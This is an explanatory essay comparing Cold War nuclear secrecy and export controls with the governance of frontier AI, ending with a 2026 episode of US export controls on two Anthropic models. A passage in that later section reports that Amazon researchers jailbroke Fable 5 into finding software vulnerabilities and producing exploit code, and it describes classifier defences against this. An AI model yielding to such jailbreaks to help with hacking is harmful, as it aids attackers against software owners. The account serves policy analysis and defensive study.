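# Cold War nuclear secrecy and export controls as a model for governing frontier AI

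## How the United States controlled nuclear knowledge and exports in the Cold War

During the Cold War the United States governed nuclear technology under a separate body of law, which made most nuclear knowledge secret, kept the material for bombs in government hands, and required permission before equipment or expert advice went abroad. Some officials and analysts now want to govern the most advanced artificial intelligence the same way, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two commercial AI models. Whether the nuclear system could work for AI depends largely on which part of it one means, because the parts worked differently and Congress rewrote the rules for industry between 1946 and 1954.

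A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell API access, which lets customers use the model over the internet without having a copy.

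### Knowledge

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, started asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold results on uranium fission, and from June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed American papers on the subject before publication. The government neither urged these efforts nor took part in them, as Arvin Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002). The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs under Army command, replaced voluntary restraint with strict rules that gave people only the information their own tasks required.

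After the war, Congress had to choose peacetime rules for nuclear information. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. No one could draw a clear line between the two, and a witness, W. H. Davis, told the Senate committee that in his experience they "run into one another in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet atomic espionage broke early in 1946, while the bill was still before Congress, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, as passed, restricted almost the whole subject.

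Congress defined Restricted Data, its term for the information it controlled, by topic. The term covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and all data on producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction) or using it to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the field, had cleared for publication. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which replaced the earlier law, kept the definition with small changes, such as adding weapon design.

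The doctrine lawyers call "born secret" comes from the words "all data" in the definition of Restricted Data. The definition applies regardless of who produced the information, how they got it, or whether any official has seen it. A calculation about making an atomic weapon is Restricted Data from the moment someone finishes it, whether in a government laboratory or at home, and remains so until the government releases it. Congress did not label Restricted Data as "classified"; Quist infers that status from the provisions for declassifying it.

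*Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department booklet, explains that nuclear information received unusual treatment because nuclear arms seemed so much more destructive than other weapons that the country needed extraordinary measures "to slow their spread". In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the drafters expected the definition to be read so literally. McMahon presented the fixed definition as a limit on officials, since the Commission could remove information from the category but only Congress could add a new subject to it.

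Under ordinary classification, which presidents run by executive order, military or diplomatic information stays unclassified until an authorised official decides that it meets the order's criteria. The government must also own or control the information, whereas Restricted Data can originate with anyone. Quist explains the difference in practical terms. In the 1940s the government ran every stage of the nuclear business, from the ore to the finished bomb, so nearly all nuclear information originated in its own programme. Other military technology came mostly from private companies that hoped to sell it, and the government had to step in to make it secret. On his account, the born-secret rule suited nuclear technology because the state already owned the field. Frontier AI is closer to the ordinary case because private companies build the models.

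Removing information from the category requires a decision. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security", a test that Quist calls severe. In 1954 Congress changed the wording to "undue risk", which leaves more room for judgement, and told the Commission to review the whole category continuously. Both rules remain in federal law, in Title 42 of the *U.S. Code*. Congress also created an intermediate category for facts about the military use of the weapons, such as their locations and numbers, which soldiers can see with an ordinary military clearance. Its name, Formerly Restricted Data, has confused many of the people who handle it, because the information is still classified.

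A person needs a clearance to hold Restricted Data. Under the 1946 Act, the Federal Bureau of Investigation examined each candidate's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Commission then decided whether access would endanger the country. Contractors and licensees had to agree in writing not to give anyone access before the Commission had decided. Companies with a commercial interest could later apply for access permits, but *10 CFR 725.6* (1976), the Energy Department rule on what permit holders may see, excludes weapon design and all Top Secret information.

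The 1946 Act cut off foreign governments from American nuclear information, including Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. Congress allowed limited sharing with *Public Law 235* (1951) and broader sharing in 1954 and 1958. The *U.S. Code* now lets the President share civilian reactor data under a formal agreement. It allows the sharing of data that would improve another country's bombs only if that country "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons."

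The criminal penalties for disclosure depend on what the person intended or had reason to believe. Under the 1946 Act, passing Restricted Data to anyone with intent to injure the United States could bring death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it. The maximum was twenty years and a $20,000 fine if the person intended to help a foreign nation, and ten years and $10,000 if the person only had reason to believe the data would be used for either purpose. Congress dropped the death penalty in 1969. Working out Restricted Data was never a crime in itself. Quist notes the odd consequence that a person without a clearance could lawfully create Restricted Data but then have no right to possess it.

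The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. The government has taken an unwilling private party to court over Restricted Data only once, in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on the hydrogen bomb. More often, officials made requests without going to court. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine deleted the sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, at the Commission's request.

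The clearest case of private knowledge becoming Restricted Data came after the Cold War. An Australian company, Silex Systems, developed SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), a method of enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors depend on. On 26 June 2001 the US Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. According to Quist, this was the first use of a 1998 regulation that requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make any such determination about private work personally and in writing.

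The best example of the "born secret" doctrine resembles ordinary classification, in that a named official made a decision about a particular technology on a known date. The Energy Department also lets researchers work openly on enrichment methods other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge until the results show a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities, so new methods are not secret from the start.

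Some of this law may already apply to AI. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that a model that writes out instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. If anyone can extract the information from an open-weight model, they argue, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs would count. This doesn't make AI itself secret, because the statutory definition covers only certain topics. A frontier model's skill at breaking into computers, for example, falls outside all of them.

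### Materials

Building a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in November 1945 that obtaining this material had been the project's hardest task, harder than building the weapon from it. Natural uranium is mostly the wrong isotope, so it has to be enriched in a large industrial plant, and plutonium is made in reactors. A government that controls these facilities and their output has strong control over who can build a bomb, regardless of what people know.

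In 1946 Congress imposed the strictest form of control, government ownership. The Commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country and compensated anyone who had held some. It also owned every plant that could produce the material, except research installations too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission could supply material to researchers, hospitals and licensees in amounts too small to build a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for something other than the stated purpose. Private parties could not export or import it.

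Government ownership gave little control without accurate records. Uranium and thorium ore could be privately owned, but once it was mined, nobody could transfer or export more than trivial amounts without a licence, and the Commission could require reports on who held, refined or shipped it. Congress also required regular records and frequent inspections for the production of fissionable material. In nuclear accounting, as in a warehouse stock check, the plant measures what comes in, what goes out and what remains, and has to explain any shortfall. The count is never exact, since some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement carries an error. But it can work, because removing a kilogram of uranium leaves the plant with a kilogram less.

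### From monopoly to licensed industry

The 1946 arrangement came close to a complete state monopoly. Besides owning the plants and the material, the government refused patents on inventions useful solely for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and cancelled existing ones in return for compensation. Inventors had to report such work to the Commission. Companies could get licences to use atomic energy once the Commission had reported to Congress on the proposed use and ninety days had passed. But the same section barred licences, with narrow exceptions, for any activity that produced fissionable material in the process. This made them nearly useless for generating electricity, because a uranium-fuelled power reactor produces plutonium, which is fissionable, as it runs.

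Companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations pressed for change, as did President Eisenhower, who offered in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries under a policy he called Atoms for Peace. The 1954 Act let private companies own and run reactors under a licence from the Commission, for up to forty years at a time. An applicant's proposed work had to serve a useful purpose proportionate to the amount of nuclear material it would use, and the applicant had to meet safety standards and give the Commission any technical data it required for defence and public safety. Companies under foreign control could not get a licence. Congress told the Commission to regulate research reactors only as much as was needed to protect the public.

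A utility owned its reactor, but the government still owned the uranium fuel, in effect rented it to the utility, and kept the right to take it back. Congress dropped the requirement of government ownership in August 1964 but, as the notes in the *U.S. Code* show, left the powers to regulate the material in place. Atomic weapons remained a government monopoly throughout, and the secrecy rules changed little.

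"The nuclear model" can therefore mean that the government should own or build frontier AI, as under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or that private laboratories should keep building it under licence while the state controls some dangerous input, as under the 1954 Act.

In 1946 Congress assumed that helping a country with reactors meant helping it towards weapons, and forbade nearly all such help. In 1954, on Quist's reading, Congress relied instead on safeguards against diversion to weapons and implicitly accepted the risk that some customers would use American reactors to make bombs.

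### Exports

Selling nuclear goods abroad under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required permissions from several offices. The Atomic Energy Commission handled most of them until Congress abolished it in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission then took over the licensing of hardware, and the Department of Energy took over control of technical assistance in 1977.

The 1954 Act allowed the export of a whole reactor or enriched fuel only under an agreement between the United States and the customer's government. Officials call this a 123 agreement, after the section of the Act that provides for it. The customer's government promised, among other things, not to use what it received for weapons and not to pass it on without American consent. Congress had a set period to examine the text before it took effect.

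The company's engineers then needed permission to give technical advice abroad. Congress had forbidden Americans to engage "directly or indirectly" in producing fissile material abroad, unless an agreement covered the work or the Commission found that it would not harm American interests. Expert advice can count as indirect engagement. The rules for it, in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover drawings, training and technical help even when none of it is classified.

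Part 810 contains a general authorisation for routine reactor work in acceptable countries, so the company may proceed and report the work afterwards. For enrichment, reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) or work in less trusted countries, it must apply for a specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy, who needs the State Department's agreement. Published information needs no authorisation. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can also require authorisation, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country (a deemed export). Restricted Data cannot be exported under Part 810, only under the separate agreements for sharing it.

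Exporting nuclear hardware or fuel required a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under 10 CFR Part 110. The State Department gathered other agencies' views and told the commissioners whether the export would harm the common defence and security. The commissioners then checked it against the "Criteria Governing United States Nuclear Exports", which Congress added to the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* in 1978. The buyer had to give access to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian material stays in civilian use. The buyer also had to guard the material, renounce any explosive use, and grant the United States a veto over resale and reprocessing.

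Major reactor components, such as the pressure vessel, counted as reactors for licensing purposes, but minor ones could be exported with fewer assurances and without a 123 agreement. The Commerce Department, which also acted on AI models in June 2026, regulated exports of turbines, computers and other goods with ordinary industrial uses.

American export licensing would have achieved little if customers could buy the same thing from France or West Germany, so the United States worked with other suppliers through two bodies with rather different aims.

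CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, met in Paris from 1950 until its members dissolved it in 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and, near the end, Australia. They kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods of military value, and agreed not to sell listed items to the Soviet bloc or China without the group's consent. Any member could block an exception. CoCom had no treaty basis, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing. If the utility in the example had been in Czechoslovakia, the manufacturer would have needed approval from CoCom as well as from the U.S. government.

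The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's nuclear explosion of May 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975, and in 1978 the group, which had grown by then, published common guidelines. These include a "trigger list" of nuclear items whose sale to a country without nuclear weapons triggers a requirement for international inspection. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

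The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are voluntary, as CoCom's lists were. But the Soviet Union, CoCom's main target, was one of the group's seven founding members. CoCom's members restricted exports to keep a rival behind, while the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Suppliers Group to keep third countries from getting the bomb. Governments setting up an export regime for AI would have to decide which of these purposes it should serve.

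## What officials have said about treating AI like nuclear technology

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the idea that the US government might classify AI widely known. They say Biden administration officials told them in 2024 that the government had classified areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics of AI.

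### The investors' account

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz told the story in July 2024, on a podcast they made to explain why they were endorsing Donald Trump. As Fortune reported that week, they had warned the Biden administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, might mean banning some higher mathematics. Andreessen then gave the reply he says they received, which he called "verbatim".

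Andreessen spoke about the meetings again after the election. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials planned "full government control" through a small number of large companies, in an exchange excerpted in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. In December 2024 he spoke to the journalist Bari Weiss for The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. A month later he gave the *New York Times* another version, which Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints at length. Horowitz gave his own account in February 2026, when an interviewer asked him about the meetings in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026).

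| Telling | What the investors say they argued | What the official said about physics | What the official said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, July 2024 | Regulating the technology could mean banning mathematics | The government made whole areas secret and the research "vanished" | It "will classify" any mathematics leading in a bad direction |
| Andreessen, December 2024 | The mathematics is already public | Whole branches went dark in the Cold War and stopped advancing | It will do the same to AI's mathematics if it decides it needs to |
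| Andreessen, January 2025 | Nobody can control open-source AI, which is mathematics and code on the internet | The government classified entire areas in the Cold War | It will do the same for mathematics or AI if it needs to |
| Horowitz, February 2026 | Restricting models means restricting mathematics | The government did this to nuclear physics in the 1940s, and some of it is still secret | "Yes, we can do that" |

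In each of Andreessen's accounts, the investors say that AI is only mathematics, and someone replies that the government has restricted science before. He consistently dates the exchange to the spring of 2024.

The accounts differ on how strong the threat was. In the July 2024 version, the official says the government will classify mathematics it dislikes. In the next two versions, the official says it will do so if it needs to, and in Horowitz's version, only that it can. Horowitz also leaves out the vanished research and has the official say only that some of the material is still classified. Andreessen's own wording varies enough that his versions can't all be verbatim.

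The speaker is also hard to identify. Andreessen usually attributes the reply to a group, while Horowitz attributes it to one man. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) describes Andreessen's alarm at a "radicalized" young staff. A month later, he told the *Times* that he and Horowitz had met very senior people. On the July podcast, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the pair listed officials they had met, including the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, but didn't attribute the remark about physics to any of them.

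Both men had an interest in the story, because their firm backs start-ups, which would suffer if the government favoured a few large AI companies. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups campaigning for Trump, according to The Free Press, in which he was a small early investor. After the election, as his interviewer at the Hoover Institution noted, he spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, where he was advising Trump. No transcript or notes of the 2024 conversation have become public. Horowitz corroborates Andreessen's account, but not independently, since they first told the story together.

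It still seems likely that someone said something like this. Horowitz's version is the least dramatic and perhaps the easiest to believe. In it, an official was told that AI is just mathematics and therefore can't be regulated, and replied that the government had restricted knowledge before. That would be a claim about what the government can do, made during an argument, which is far from a plan to classify AI.

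On 1 March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded "True" to a 2024 clip of Andreessen describing the Biden administration's attempt to control AI. Sacks's post drew nearly 60 million views that day, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site. Sacks had not served under Biden, so his endorsement adds no evidence about the meeting.

### Replies

The most direct reply from a Biden official came in March 2025 from Ben Buchanan, the former White House special adviser on AI. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein (2025) played him a recording of Andreessen's account and asked whether he had been there. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once, and that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competition. The recording stopped before the remark about physics, so Buchanan neither confirmed nor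 denied it.

He defended the administration's record instead. He said that Biden's executive order on AI had a long section on competition and that the government's purchasing rules directed agencies to buy from a wide range of suppliers. The administration asked for public comment on open-weight models and concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, though officials should keep watching. He said the closest the administration came to regulation was requiring the top few laboratories to share the results of their safety tests.

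In the month Andreessen first made his claim, the Biden administration's published policy conflicted with the plan he describes. That doesn't settle what an official said in private. It also doesn't show what a second Biden term would have brought, because the administration had kept open the option of restricting open-weight models later.

Sullivan has since described AI policy in terms that are hard to reconcile with a plan for nuclear-style secrecy. In October 2024 he launched a presidential memorandum on AI (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*). The following year, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he explained that the memorandum's main message was that America led in building AI but lagged in using it for national security. He thought it was too early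 for detailed rules and preferred to prepare tools that Congress or the executive could use as the technology developed.

Both men stress that AI, unlike nuclear technology, was developed largely outside government. Sullivan called AI the first technology this important to national security that the government "had very little to do with". Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the government paid for nuclear weapons and space technology, while AI has come almost entirely from private companies. He did see a nuclear-era model in Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear-powered fleet. Buchanan hoped that someone similar would bring commercial AI into military operations, which would mean wider use of the technology inside government.

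Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputed another part of the story when Weiss asked him about Andreessen's account in an interview, which Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* describes. According to TechCrunch, Altman said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard a plan to let only a few firms build AI. His denial does not address the remark about physics. He may also have been in different meetings, and OpenAI would probably have been one of the few firms allowed to build AI.

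Techdirt points out that the investors had said nothing publicly about the Trump administration's own restrictions on AI models in June 2026, and concludes that they had cared about access to power all along. That may damage their claim to have acted on principle, but it has little bearing on whether they reported the conversation accurately.

### Did the government classify whole areas of physics?

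The wording of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which covered "all data" within its definition, comes close to supporting an official's claim that the government classified "entire areas." But the definition left out a great deal of nuclear physics, including most research on the structure of the nucleus, radioactivity and cosmic rays, which physicists continued to publish in ordinary journals. The Atomic Energy Commission also released much of what the law had covered.

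Some of the basic science was public before wartime secrecy began. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their discovery of fission in January 1939. Secrecy then delayed the publication of other results, such as the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's group wrote up in 1941 and published in 1946. In August 1945, within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the U.S. Army released an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth that explained the general physics behind the bomb but left out the design.

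Reactor physics stayed largely secret for another decade. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, under the Atoms for Peace policy, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union published much of what each had withheld. This included measurements of how readily uranium and plutonium nuclei absorb neutrons and split, which reactor designers need.

Fusion research followed a similar course. In the early 1950s the Commission set up a secret programme on controlled fusion, which aims to generate power by joining light nuclei. The American and British governments declassified the research in 1958. They kept parts of laser fusion secret for much longer, because a fuel pellet compressed by radiation works somewhat like a hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department released most of that material in the early 1990s.

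Uranium enrichment is the closest match to Andreessen's description of research going dark. In 1960 the engineer Gernot Zippe described an efficient gas centrifuge in an unclassified American report, and the government soon classified further work on the machines. Private companies gave up their own research, but the Commission's contractors continued in secret. The key details of centrifuges and gaseous diffusion remain classified.

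Weapon design has stayed the most secret part of nuclear technology. In 1979 the Energy Department declassified a one-sentence outline of the hydrogen bomb, in which radiation from a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate package of fusion fuel. Dimensions, materials and detailed calculations are still Restricted Data.

Horowitz's version of the remark is roughly accurate, since the government restricted nuclear physics in the 1940s and some of it is still secret. The stronger claim, that the research vanished, is wrong. Weapons research grew enormously after 1946, in government laboratories with government money, though outsiders could no longer follow it, which matters a good deal to a start-up or a university.

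Horowitz wonders whether secrecy also hid ideas that would have helped with the deepest problems in physics. He finds it startling how little progress there has been since Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann, though he says he doesn't know what the government classified. History gives his suspicion little support, since physicists built the present theory of elementary particles in the 1960s and 1970s, well after the Atomic Energy Act, and published it openly.

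Nuclear secrecy also offers little precedent for classifying mathematics. Andreessen said he feared that linear algebra, which students learn in their first years at university, could become a state secret. The bomb also depended on mathematics, and the government allowed some of the newest work to be published fairly early. Scientists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, developed the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer from many random trials, partly to calculate how neutrons move through a weapon. Two of them, Nicholas Metropolis and Stanislaw Ulam, published it in a statistics journal in 1949. The government kept the method's application to a particular device secret. By analogy, a government might restrict a particular training method or a set of model weights without restricting the underlying algebra.

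### What serving officials said in 2026

Two Trump administration officials have since spoken publicly under their own names, so there is much less doubt about what they said. On 30 June 2026 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told a technology conference in Washington that it would be "not misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"* took this as a tacit defence of the export controls the Commerce Department had imposed on two of Anthropic's models that month.

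Ratcliffe compared the dangers of AI and nuclear technology. In TAG24's account of the speech, he warned that adversaries were trying to steal American advances, but he did not propose to classify AI or regulate it under anything like the Atomic Energy Act. Much of what he said suggested closer dealings with the industry. He praised the CIA's use of American technology and mentioned his meetings with Elon Musk and executives from Amazon, Google and Dell. Amazon's cloud business, which hosted the speech, announced a billion dollars in credits for the intelligence agencies.

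Accepting the comparison doesn't settle which controls to adopt. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the danger from nuclear weapons was far greater afterwards than in 1946. Congress still loosened the law in 1954. Legislators had to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of the controls and consider whether they worked, and anyone who calls AI a digital nuclear weapon still has to do the same.

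In October 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael also sits on the "super intelligence" task force that Trump had just set up.

This is more concrete than Ratcliffe's comparison, but it isn't a proposal to classify AI either, since a company under an export control can still sell the same thing openly at home. Michael's condition also departs from nuclear practice. The criteria Congress wrote for nuclear exports in 1978 concern the buyer's conduct, whereas Michael would base the decision on how the American seller behaves towards its own government.

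## The export controls on AI models in June 2026 and what followed

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. Ten days later his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent one company a letter requiring it to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. Much of the later argument is about whether companies could still treat the executive order as optional after seeing the letter.

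### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about computer security. It gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models meet that threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning what the threshold is.

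The departments also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joins can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The company and the government choose these partners together. The order sets no date for the public launch, which could come well after the partners have the model.

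The order includes the partners for defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them or help the owner fix them, and the order is meant to give owners a head start. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Three days later Trump issued a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, directing agencies to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

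The order's section on frontier models ends with a reassurance to industry that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials can't claim a licensing power from that section, but it doesn't ban licensing under other laws, and they keep any powers those laws give them. A later clause preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The Commerce Department's authority over exports comes from a statute, so the letter of 12 June didn't contradict the wording of the order, even though the two looked odd together.

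The Congressional Research Service compared covered models to sensors, lasers and other dual-use goods under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international export-control agreement that succeeded CoCom. It also warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if big developers decline to join, and that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. It added that gathering sensitive details about models in federal computer systems gives hackers a reason to attack those systems.

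### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations that used it for cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

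Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Officials later said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the warning (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

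Officials also worried about who was using Mythos, the less protected model. They thought Anthropic had given it to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreigner, including those in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter (*Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026).

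The Commerce Department normally controls exports through published rules and lists, but it can also notify a single company, in writing and in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Lawyers call this notice an is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the procedure and questions whether it applies to the use of a model over the internet. One of Anthropic's customers has since sued over that question.

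The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees because of the deemed-export rule, which works much as it does in nuclear law. The rules treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. If a Canadian on a work visa opened Mythos 5 in Anthropic's offices, the government would consider that an export to Canada.

The licence requirement did not cover Americans using the models in the United States, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and the letter took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone that evening, leaving its older models available. The risk of criminal penalties for mistakenly serving a foreign customer was reason enough for the shutdown, though it may also have served a political purpose, as Reddie suggests.

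It is harder to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was, because most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. On the day of the letter, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given its evidence only verbally. By the end of June, Anthropic had acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

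Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. The company was testing its own product and wanted the controls lifted, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

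Anthropic also argued more broadly that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. The company said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and complained that this action had not followed such a process.

Some in Congress were also uneasy about the method. The Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that requiring a licence to distribute a model publicly was a significant new use of export controls, even though the requirement concerned a single company.

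### The letters of 26 and 30 June

On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick sent another that removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an attached list, Annex A, and to their foreign employees. It also allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the model again. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Axios, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

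Fable 5 remained under export controls. For a few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, which had stronger ones. This makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to know who the users were than if they wanted to keep the more dangerous product off the market. Mythos 5 went to institutions that officials could check by name, whereas Fable 5 was for anyone with an account.

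Allied governments had no such list to join. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated to depend on decisions in Washington, and many foreign organisations did not know when they would get access.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). AI researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean making a model behave as its designers intend.

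Anthropic made a modest technical change by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, according to the company, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for the original shutdown looks weaker, though this account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic.

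Anthropic also gave undertakings about its future conduct. In the letter of 30 June, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, Lutnick recorded its agreement to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, and to report malicious activity. DW lists a further promise to look for security risks and address them. The company's own announcement went into more detail:

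- Before broad release, it would give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them.
- It would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and supply a significant amount of compute, the processing work needed to run and test models.
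- It would help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick kept the department's power to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This gave the promises more force than an ordinary voluntary agreement, because Anthropic had just lost its two best models for over two weeks and knew that another letter could take them away again. Emil Michael warned in October that AI companies that don't cooperate could face export controls, which would put Anthropic's competitors under the same threat.

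The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure, though a government might reasonably want someone else to do the scoring.

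### OpenAI's limited release

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

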